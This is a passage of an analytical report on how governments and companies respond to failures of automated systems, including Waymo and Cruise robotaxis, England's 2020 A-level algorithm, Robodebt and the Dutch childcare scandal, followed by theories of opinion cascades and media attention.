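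The DMV had acted against one company, so Waymo kept its permits and lost its main local rival. Its parent company, Alphabet, was also willing to keep funding it. State legislators added conditions. A 2024 law requires companies to run an emergency phone line and let emergency workers move a stranded car. It also lets police issue a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass that notice to the DMV. The DMV widened Waymo's permitted area again in November 2025, when the company was already providing over a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

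Waymo could also defend itself with mileage data, which it publishes voluntarily and other companies did not provide. The federal government requires companies to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes over the full distance. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault and injuries to anyone involved.

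The human rate comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

The comparison has other, more important limits. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so it cannot show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars had problems soon afterwards.

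An independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted 64 crashes that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

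Waymo reports its largest cut in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two results cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so both can be right, but someone quoting a single percentage for "safety" could choose almost any number between them. The overall evidence is still strong that Waymo's cars crash less and hurt fewer people on city streets than the drivers around them.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

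On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and another had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The department called the repeated intrusions into work zones an imminent hazard. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, but the company's corrections had not stopped them.

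The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its service on city streets continued.

Waymo also recalled about 3,500 vehicles earlier in the year to correct their software after one drove into floodwater in Texas, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such a recall often means a software update, and the cars may keep running in the meantime, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are.

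### Why good statistics and bad videos coexist

Waymo's injury figures count only crashes in which someone is hurt. They leave out a car that drives into a closed work zone without hurting anyone, or one that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. They also leave out most of San Francisco's complaints. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road, and traffic jams on 4 July 2026 added to the scrutiny (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

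Growth also makes failures more visible even as the cars improve. Suppose a company drives one million miles a week with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, then expands to ten million miles a week and halves that rate. Its injury crashes rise from about two every three weeks to more than three a week. Human drivers would have about 38 a week over the same distance, but there is no footage of the 34 or so crashes avoided, and the people who would have been hurt don't know it.

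The videos are useful evidence because every car running the same software may share the same flaw, whereas we learn little about other drivers when a drunk driver hits someone. That is why the DMV treated the way one Cruise car pulled over as evidence about the rest. One failure can justify stopping a fleet until engineers know the cause, even if the fleet's average record is good. But the crash rate is a better guide to whether cities should allow robotaxis at all.

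People with different responsibilities therefore draw on different evidence. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks on Waymo's data, saw a potential public health breakthrough, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). Officials who have to keep streets clear for fire engines focus on the stalled cars. When California allowed testing of driverless heavy trucks in 2026, the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to overturn the rules and cited Waymo's incidents as a warning. Some street-safety advocates accept that Waymo is safer than human drivers but think human driving is far too low a standard, as in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

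Few of the officials, researchers and unions in this debate seem to have changed their minds. San Francisco officials objected before the Cruise crash, after it and again in July 2026, while state regulators kept approving expansion between suspensions. Much of the apparent swing in opinion comes from reporters calling different people after different events. They call researchers when a new safety study is published, and city officials and unions when a car stalls or goes where it shouldn't.

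### Suspending a permit and passing a law

California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and 11 days after seeing the full video. A deputy director signed the order to stop driverless testing, and asking for a hearing would not have delayed it. The suspension had no set end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023); Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return. The order affected only one company, so officials did not need to settle the wider debate over self-driving cars.

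That speed depended on slow work years earlier. California legislators authorised testing in 2012, and the DMV finished its rules for driverless cars in 2018. It then spent 20 months, from August 2024 to April 2026, revising them. Under the new rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet, hours, area or type of road, for example by banning its cars from freeways, without suspending the whole permit. In 2023 the DMV could have kept Cruise on the road only if the company agreed to limits, but in 2026 it could impose them on Waymo and leave the city service running.

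Passing a statute requires agreement about the technology in general, including who pays for injuries and whether states keep their powers. Congress has tried and failed to reach that agreement since 2017. A new version of the SELF DRIVE Act, which came before a House subcommittee in early 2026, would limit each manufacturer to 90,000 exempt vehicles a year. That July, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) still blamed trial lawyers, who had helped to stall the Senate bill eight years earlier.

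Federal regulators have moved toward both looser and tighter rules for driverless cars without waiting for Congress. In July, the head of the road safety agency said it would "absolutely" consider dropping the requirement for steering wheels in these cars (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). A week later, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was also working on new safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). In August 2026, states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks (Chenoweth, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026), and Congress had yet to pass a national law on self-driving vehicles.

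## Why are some government algorithms dropped in days and others after years?

California could suspend the driverless-car company Cruise within weeks partly because it was acting against a company. When a government runs the system itself, ministers who drop it have to admit their own mistake. British ministers did so in August 2020, four days after students in England received A-level grades set by an algorithm. Australia's government took more than four years to drop Robodebt, a scheme that billed welfare recipients for debts many of them did not owe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for years before the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

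### How England graded students without exams

Most English students take A-levels at 18, and universities offer them places conditional on certain grades. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of Covid-19. Roger Taylor, chair of the exams regulator Ofqual, told MPs that it had advised holding the exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told Ofqual to have grades calculated and keep national results close to those of earlier years.

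For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have earned and ranked their students from best to worst. The grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual. In larger classes the model therefore used the ranking and ignored the grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example of a school with 35 students in one subject. For each grade, the model computed

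P = c + r(q − p)

where *P* is the share of this year's students who should get that grade or better. For a B, the steps were:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the past three years. Of its earlier students, 42.7% had earned a B or better (*c*).
2. Use exam results at 16 to compare this year's students with the earlier ones. If both groups had followed the national pattern, 43.7% of this year's students (*q*) and 38.3% of the earlier ones (*p*) would have earned a B or better, so this year's group was stronger by 5.4 points.
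3. Shrink that difference to allow for students whose earlier results were missing. Here *r* was 0.89, so *P* was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5%.
4. Go down the teachers' ranking until the shares match. The closest match was 17 students out of 35, so the 17th student got a B and the 18th a C, whatever grades their teachers had submitted.
5. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally, which could move students near a boundary up or down.

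A brilliant student had little chance of an A* at a school where nobody had earned one recently. Ofqual knew this and relied on appeals to correct it.

The model was also unreliable for small classes, so teachers' grades counted for more where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject. In the smallest groups, teachers' grades decided the result. This helped private schools, where small classes are common. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Taylor replied that private schools would have had a bigger advantage without the model.

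The model lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades that teachers had submitted (39.1%). It left 58.7% unchanged and raised the rest. Most reductions were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

Ofqual had tested about a dozen models and found the chosen one roughly as accurate as ordinary exam marking. Taylor explained to the MPs why this satisfied no one. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them miss it on the day in a normal year. The model had to choose the 200 in advance, and each could reasonably say they were an A-grade student.

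### Four days in August

Scotland had already had the same dispute. Its students received their results on 4 August from a similar model, which had cut pass rates most in the poorest areas. Scottish ministers restored the teachers' grades on 11 August, two days before England's results were due. Williamson responded by promising that English students could appeal using their mock exam grades. Ofqual warned him that this was very risky because schools had no standard way of running mocks.

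Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the English results "robust", but two ministers soon broke ranks to express concern, according to The Independent. On Saturday 15 August, Williamson was still insisting "No U-turn, no change", according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. That afternoon Ofqual published its rules for mock appeals, which it believed his office had approved. Williamson telephoned in the evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about 10 pm. By then it seemed that appeals would give 85% to 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, but too late for some university places, and would leave out students without a usable mock result. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided that only teachers' grades would work, and the government announced the change on Monday.

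In Ofqual's spring consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of adjusting teachers' grades statistically, though only 45% of teachers' groups and unions did, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). A critic quoted in Tes, an education magazine, explained the method's flaws to officials and ministers before results day. The critic said they seemed to agree, but nobody changed anything.

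### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not supply payslips, the department often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned this average every fortnight.

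For example, a woman might earn $13,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. She would correctly report no income for those 13 fortnights, but the department would average her $13,000 over the whole year and treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rule, the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $200 a fortnight and demand $2,600, although she owed nothing.

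Income averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it fails for many people with irregular work, particularly students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

The government was warned repeatedly. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the plan would not comply with the law. Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP, raised complaints with ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016 (Wilkie 2023, *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*). By the end of that year the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). But the tribunal did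 not publish those decisions, which bound the department only in the case at hand, and the government avoided a wider ruling by not appealing.

When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero before a judge could rule. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which compares how officials respond to such challenges, calls this kind of tactic "strategic concession and delay". A second claimant, Deanna Amato, kept her case going. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging and conceded in court that hers was unlawful.

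The government announced refunds of $721 million in May 2020. It had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Labor Party won office in May 2022 and set up a Royal Commission that August, so the full official condemnation came more from a change of government than from officials changing their minds. The commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government agreed to a further $475 million in compensation in 2025. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a survey of legal disputes over algorithms, lists the case at $2.4 billion.

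### Risk selection and harsh law in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped decide whom officials investigated, but law and official practice made the consequences ruinous. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims, according to *AI Debris* (2026). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

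Officials and judges read the benefits law as all or nothing, so if a family received €10,000 for a year of childcare but could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. Families could face such demands for failing to send documents on time, and the authority refused them debt relief (DutchNews (2023)). These rules would still have ruined families if the model had been unbiased, though perhaps different families. Some of the worst treatment did not need a model. In 2014 officials stopped benefits for about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

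Parliament had helped to create this regime. After newspapers and broadcasters exposed benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013, MPs demanded tougher action. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised politicians and the press for the hype. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority warned that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority that August. Two MPs, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats, kept pressing ministers, while journalists found more victims.

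The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee found in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, AP reported. The committee also blamed ministers, parliament and judges, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and won it.

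### Why England moved faster

| | A-level grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm arrived | To all students on one morning | In letters over four years | In separate demands over many years |
| Who suffered | Students from every social class | Current and former welfare recipients | Parents on benefits, many from ethnic minorities |
| Alternative | Teachers' grades, already collected | Checking actual fortnightly earnings | Reclaiming only the amount in error |
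| Deadline | University admissions | None until the court case | None |
| Direct cost of admitting error | Little money | Large refunds | At least €30,000 per family |

People warned all three governments, so a lack of warning cannot explain the difference. Technical difficulty cannot explain it either. Robodebt's income averaging was primary-school arithmetic and lasted four years, while the A-level model, which few people outside Ofqual could have reproduced, was dropped within days.

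Whether people were harmed at the same time probably mattered a great deal. Results day fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and students could compare grades with classmates within minutes. Someone who gets a debt letter alone may assume the mistake is theirs, and the government can cancel one debt without changing the system. Collective lawsuits can partly overcome this problem. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how Dutch civil rights groups challenged the whole of SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, and a court halted it in 2020. But Robodebt continued even though its critics got plenty of attention at the end of 2016, so attention alone is not enough.

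The victims' social standing may also help explain the difference. Many Conservative MPs had constituents whose children had lost university places, and nobody suspected those children of cheating. The victims of Robodebt and the Dutch system were accused of taking public money, which made their complaints easier to dismiss.

All three governments had an alternative, but only England's was ready to use and cheap for the government. Schools had already submitted their own grades for students in June. Students whose calculated grades were higher could keep them, according to the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, so no student's grade fell. The burden fell on universities, which had more qualified applicants than they had planned for. One MP on the education committee said in September that he was getting more complaints about the U-turn than about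 the original results. In Australia, checking actual earnings would have required more staff and removed much of the saving the government had budgeted for.

The university admissions deadline helps explain why England dropped its grading algorithm in days rather than months. Ofqual could not have finished hundreds of thousands of appeals before courses filled up. Australia's government faced no such deadline over Robodebt until Amato's case approached a hearing, when it conceded the case.

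Admitting error also becomes harder the longer a system runs. Each month of Robodebt added to the money the government might have to refund. Scott Morrison, who had put the scheme forward as social services minister in 2015, became prime minister in 2018, so conceding then also meant admitting that the prime minister had been wrong. Williamson's policy was four days old when the government dropped it, and there were no refunds to pay.

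England had every condition for a quick reversal and the other two countries had almost none, so we cannot use these three cases to separate the effects of timing, social standing, the deadline and how much there was to lose by admitting error. Adding Scotland does not help, because it shared the conditions that favored a quick reversal in England. The three cases also include only systems that ended, so we can learn nothing from them about systems that survive.

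Cases that separate simultaneous harm from social standing would be more useful. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of respected local shopkeepers, one at a time, because of faults in its accounting software, and they waited up to two decades for justice. *Beyond Explanation* records that Californians who were locked out of unemployment benefits all at once in 2021 obtained a remedy. Together, these cases suggest that simultaneous harm matters more than social standing, but the comparison is imperfect because many of the Californians had held steady jobs until the pandemic.

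### What each government changed

England abandoned the model. In 2021, when Covid-19 again prevented exams, the government used teachers' grades without an algorithm, and exams returned in 2022. Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's top civil servant left within ten days of the U-turn. Williamson offered to resign, but Johnson refused, according to Schools Week. Some local councils also dropped algorithms for welfare decisions at about this time, though that trend had begun earlier, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) notes. The statistics regulator worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a backlash (Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*).

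Australia stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for a debt, but moved slowly on automated decisions in general. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In late 2024 the government was still consulting on a legal framework for such decisions.

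The Dutch government launched a public register of algorithms in 2022 and promised to overhaul the benefits system. Two years later, a second parliamentary inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen again. Many families were still waiting for compensation in 2024 (DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024)), yet the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, those payments would come to €600 million.

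## What sets off a reversal?

Officials in England, Australia and the Netherlands all received warnings about their algorithms but responded at very different speeds. The table below compares twelve episodes from the cases so far, fastest first. Response time is measured from the event or disclosure that critics relied on most to the first formal act that answered them, such as a vote, an order, a fine, a resignation or the withdrawal of a product. In the slow cases the starting date is a matter of judgement, so those times are rough.

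| Episode | Trigger | Earlier criticism | Who moved first | Time | First formal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | Results day, August 2020 | Warnings to officials and ministers | Two ministers | 4 days | Government restores teachers' grades |
| Uber, Arizona | Death of a pedestrian, March 2018 | Senators' objections on safety | Governor Ducey | 8 days | State suspends Uber's tests |
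| Companies selling facial recognition | Murder of George Floyd, May 2020 | Studies of bias, city bans | IBM | 14 days | IBM withdraws its general-purpose product |
| Cruise, California | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023 | City's complaints about blocked streets | State DMV | 22 days | DMV suspends driverless permits |
| New Orleans ban | Report of hidden police searches, late 2020 | Local campaign against surveillance | No clear case | About 1 month | Council bans facial recognition |
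| Meta's fact-checking | Trump's election, November 2024 | Years of Republican complaints | Mark Zuckerberg | About 2 months | Meta ends the US programme |
| New Orleans repeal | Rise in murders, early 2022 | Police objections to the ban | One councillor, joined by new members | About 6 months | Council allows searches again |
| Action against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica | Exposure of data harvesting, March 2018 | Fake news, Russian posts | Early enthusiasts such as Wael Ghonim | About 7 months | UK data protection regulator fines Facebook |
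| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's criticism, August 2017 | A tax authority lawyer's warning | MPs who had once wanted tougher action | About 28 months | Junior minister resigns |
| Ranked feeds for children | Haugen's documents, autumn 2021 | Campaigns over privacy and misinformation | No clear case | About 32 months | New York restricts ranked feeds for minors |
| Pretrial risk scores | ProPublica's error rates, May 2016 | Warnings of racial bias | Defence lawyers' organisations | About 3 years | Alaska repeals its tool |
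| Robodebt, Australia | Outcry over debt letters, late 2016 | Internal legal advice | Government, facing a court hearing | About 3 years | Government stops relying solely on averaging |

### Five possible causes

A vivid event came before each of the four fastest responses and none of the five slowest. Ministers, a governor, a company and a state agency took the four fastest decisions, and none of them needed a vote. The power to act alone made a quick response possible, but it doesn't fully explain the speed, because Australian ministers could also have stopped Robodebt without a vote and let it run for about three years after the outcry. In the fastest cases, a sudden harm also gave decision-makers a reason to use that power.

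The event that sets off a reversal need not involve the algorithm. Facial recognition played no part in George Floyd's murder, but the protests that followed made any technology that might lead police to the wrong Black man much harder to defend. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist at the data company ZoomInfo, told a conference in 2026 that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered.

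New evidence has been a weaker trigger. ProPublica's figures changed the argument about risk scores within weeks, but the first repeal in the table came three years later. Police in New Orleans reported that their first searches had led to no arrests, but two years later council members proposed to legalise live scanning. Studies rarely force a decision by a particular date, and officials who dislike the findings can wait for another study.

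An insider's disclosure can show what an organisation knew, which a study by outsiders usually can't. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told the same conference that the harms of social media were hard to prove, and that it took whistleblowers and internal studies to get enough evidence to act. Warnings also had to become public to have this effect. Lawyers inside the Australian and Dutch governments gave warnings that would have been damaging if a newspaper had published them, but the warnings stayed internal and the systems kept running. Even public disclosure doesn't guarantee quick action. New York passed its law almost three years after Haugen came forward.

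Most defections by former supporters came too late to be the trigger. The Pretrial Justice Institute turned against risk scores in 2020, two years after 119 organisations had done so. Ghonim criticised social media so early that few politicians joined him. IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition looks more like a cause, because Amazon and Microsoft followed within three days. A defection probably has the most effect when others are almost ready to follow.

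Wider political changes best explain the moves to loosen restrictions. New Orleans and Virginia allowed facial recognition again, and Meta dropped fact-checking, within about nine months of elections that changed who held office. These are only three cases, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that a sudden harm usually helps people who want to restrict a system, so those who want to lift a restriction have to wait for new office-holders or for a different problem, such as crime, to become more urgent.

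### How a complaint spreads

Every case in the table drew criticism before opinion reversed, so the existence of critics alone cannot explain the timing. An explanation has to show why people who have ignored a complaint for years suddenly start repeating it.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable, so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two processes that usually occur together.

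In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject assume that others know more. One legislator calls risk scores racist, a second believes her, and a third assumes that two colleagues wouldn't both be wrong. By the time a tenth agrees, the claim seems to have broad support, though perhaps only the first has read any research. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval or avoid criticism. Disagreeing takes more explanation than agreeing, so some doubters keep quiet. Officials may even exaggerate a danger before anyone pressures them, in case the public later comes to fear it. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance.

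Activists, companies and officials can start a cascade deliberately by drawing attention to memorable cases. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs. Their examples are mostly scares over what they consider minor risks, such as the chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and they propose ways to shield regulators from public pressure. But they accept that these campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. A belief that spreads through a cascade may be true or false, and the Robodebt letters did demand money that people didn't owe.

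Cascades can also spread through one group without reaching another, because people with plenty of information of their own may not be swayed. This fits the dispute over pretrial scores. Civil rights groups and reform advocates turned against the tools, while the pretrial agencies that used them every day endorsed them again within a week of the Pretrial Justice Institute's announcement. The agencies also had an interest in keeping their tools, so their knowledge may not fully explain the endorsement. A small shock can also reverse beliefs that rest on little information.

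### What people think and what they say

Cascades are hard to foresee partly because people hide their opinions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines why revolutions surprise almost everyone but look inevitable afterward. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed.

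In Kuran's model, each person weighs two things. Siding with a camp in public brings approval, and more of it as the camp grows. Saying something one doesn't believe has a cost, which rises with the distance between the statement and the belief. Let *x* be a person's private view of a policy, from 0 (firmly for) to 1 (firmly against), and let *S* be the share of people who publicly oppose it. In the simplest version, approval and honesty count equally and both change in a straight line. Then

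- supporting the policy in public is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*)
- opposing it in public is worth *S* + *x*

A person publicly opposes the policy once *S*, the share of people who already do, is greater than 1 − *x*, where *x* is that person's private opposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a private view of 0.8 speaks out once more than 20% of people have. Someone at 0.3, who mildly favours the policy, will still denounce it once more than 70% have. A policy can therefore look secure while most people dislike it, and can later look more unpopular than it is.

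Kuran uses this to explain why collapses look inevitable in hindsight. Once speaking out is safe, people reveal old grievances, and historians treat them as evidence that the collapse was bound to happen. The same could apply to accounts of algorithmic scandals, including the table above, because earlier criticism is much easier to find after a reversal than before one.

The theory is hard to test on individuals. Zuckerberg called fact-checkers biased after his company had paid for their work for eight years. His public statements don't show whether he hid his doubts while Democrats were in power, hid his support once Republicans returned, or changed his mind.

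### Ten legislators

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how individual tipping points combine. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose ten legislators dislike a risk score and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The legislator with threshold 0 speaks out unprompted. The legislator with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

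Now suppose the legislator with threshold 1 needs two others to speak first. The first legislator speaks out, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but public opposition has fallen from ten legislators to one. If instead the legislator with threshold 5 needed six others, five would speak.

Granovetter's general rule is

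*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by step *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. In the first group this happens only when everyone has spoken, and in the second it happens at 10%.

Reporters would probably describe the first group as united in opposition and the second as untroubled apart from one eccentric. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give an even starker example, a group in which everyone is eager to act but has a threshold of 1, so nobody acts because nobody will go first.

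Macy and Evtushenko also found that most of the unpredictability Granovetter had found disappeared in simulations where people sometimes made mistakes. Granovetter's people always act once their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of acting too early, failing to act or dropping out. At one of the noise levels they used, each of the two legislators who need two others would have about a 12% chance of speaking at any step after hearing only one. Over several steps, someone is likely to speak early and bridge the gap that stopped the second group.

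Chance makes strong private opposition more likely to come out eventually, but it does not help forecasters predict when. The effect is also much weaker in small groups, so a city council or a committee of ten may remain almost as unpredictable as in Granovetter's model. An anonymous survey of the committee would not solve the problem, because two legislators who dislike a policy equally may differ in how many others must object before they will.

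A sequence that fits the model also cannot prove that a cascade took place. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted one after another, as they would have if their thresholds were 0, 1 and 2. But they might have acted on the same dates if each had been responding separately to the same protests. Evidence that they influenced one another would have to come from inside the companies, such as emails that discuss a rival's announcement.

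### What a media storm does to Congress

Both theories assume that people notice what others are saying, and for politicians much of that comes through the news. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, tested whether Congress reacts more strongly when coverage surges. They defined a media storm by three conditions:

- coverage of a subject rises by at least 150% on the previous week
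- it takes up at least 20% of the front page
- it lasts for at least a week

The study used 31,034 front-page stories in *The New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006, sorted into 16 areas of domestic policy. It identified 61 domestic media storms, including those over Hurricane Katrina and the shootings at Columbine High School. It compared each area's monthly share of hearings with its share of front-page stories over the previous three months, allowing for past hearings, the time of year and public concern.

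In normal times, a rise of one percentage point in an area's share of coverage went with a rise of 0.26 points in its share of hearings. If there had been a storm in the previous three months, hearings rose by 0.39 points, about 50% more.

The estimates are less dramatic than they first appear. Storms also have a lower starting point in the model, so a storm is associated with more hearings than equally heavy non-storm coverage only if the area fills more than about 18% of the front page over three months. The average area filled 3%. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed months with and without storms separately, they found a larger difference, but it was only marginally significant. They also do not treat newspapers as an independent cause, because front pages partly reflect events that Congress would have noticed anyway.

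Few algorithmic scandals would meet the definition of a storm. George Floyd's murder and the protests did, but it is hard to imagine error rates in a risk score filling a fifth of a national front page for a week. Amber Boydstun, who co-wrote the study, has since worked with colleagues on what starts a storm. According to UC Davis, her university, the ingredients include "heat", a dramatic event or discovery, and "fuel", a political and cultural landscape in which the story will spread. After 2016 the landscape was very receptive to stories about risk scores, but no event involving them was as dramatic as Floyd's murder.

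### Do reporters lead officials or follow them?

Officials may also influence the press. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, that leading news organisations "index" their coverage to official debate. Reporters include a wider range of views when powerful officials disagree than when they agree. When officials are united, critics outside government still get into the news, but mostly through protests or lawbreaking, which show them in a bad light.

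Bennett tested the idea on four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He found that coverage followed the debate in government and had little relation to public opinion. He also describes complaining to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw that the network had virtually dropped El Salvador as a subject once Congress agreed on a policy. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

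Indexing, in which officials disagree first and critical coverage follows, fits only some of the algorithm cases. It fits robotaxis in San Francisco, where city officials were complaining months before the Cruise crash, and the New Orleans repeal, which the mayor and police led. But journalists started several of the other disputes. ProPublica calculated error rates that no official had asked for, and The Lens revealed searches that the New Orleans police had denied. Reporters also exposed Cambridge Analytica, with the help of a former employee.

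Walgrave and colleagues found that press coverage and hearings influenced each other, and that coverage had the stronger effect. Their method could miss part of the press's influence, because officials sometimes act before a story appears, as the New Orleans police superintendent did when The Washington Post asked about live facial recognition alerts. In a count of published articles, her decision would come first, and the newspaper would seem to have followed her.

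On balance, the cases support indexing as an account of the later stages of a dispute. Bennett's examples came from foreign policy, which presidents and Congress debate constantly. Officials seldom debate how a risk score works, so at first reporters have no official disagreement to follow, and an investigation can frame the dispute. After that, reporters need new material, which officials provide when they resign, sue or contradict each other. England's ministers did so within days, whereas the Australian government defended Robodebt in public while quietly settling individual cases.

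### Scandals that changed nothing

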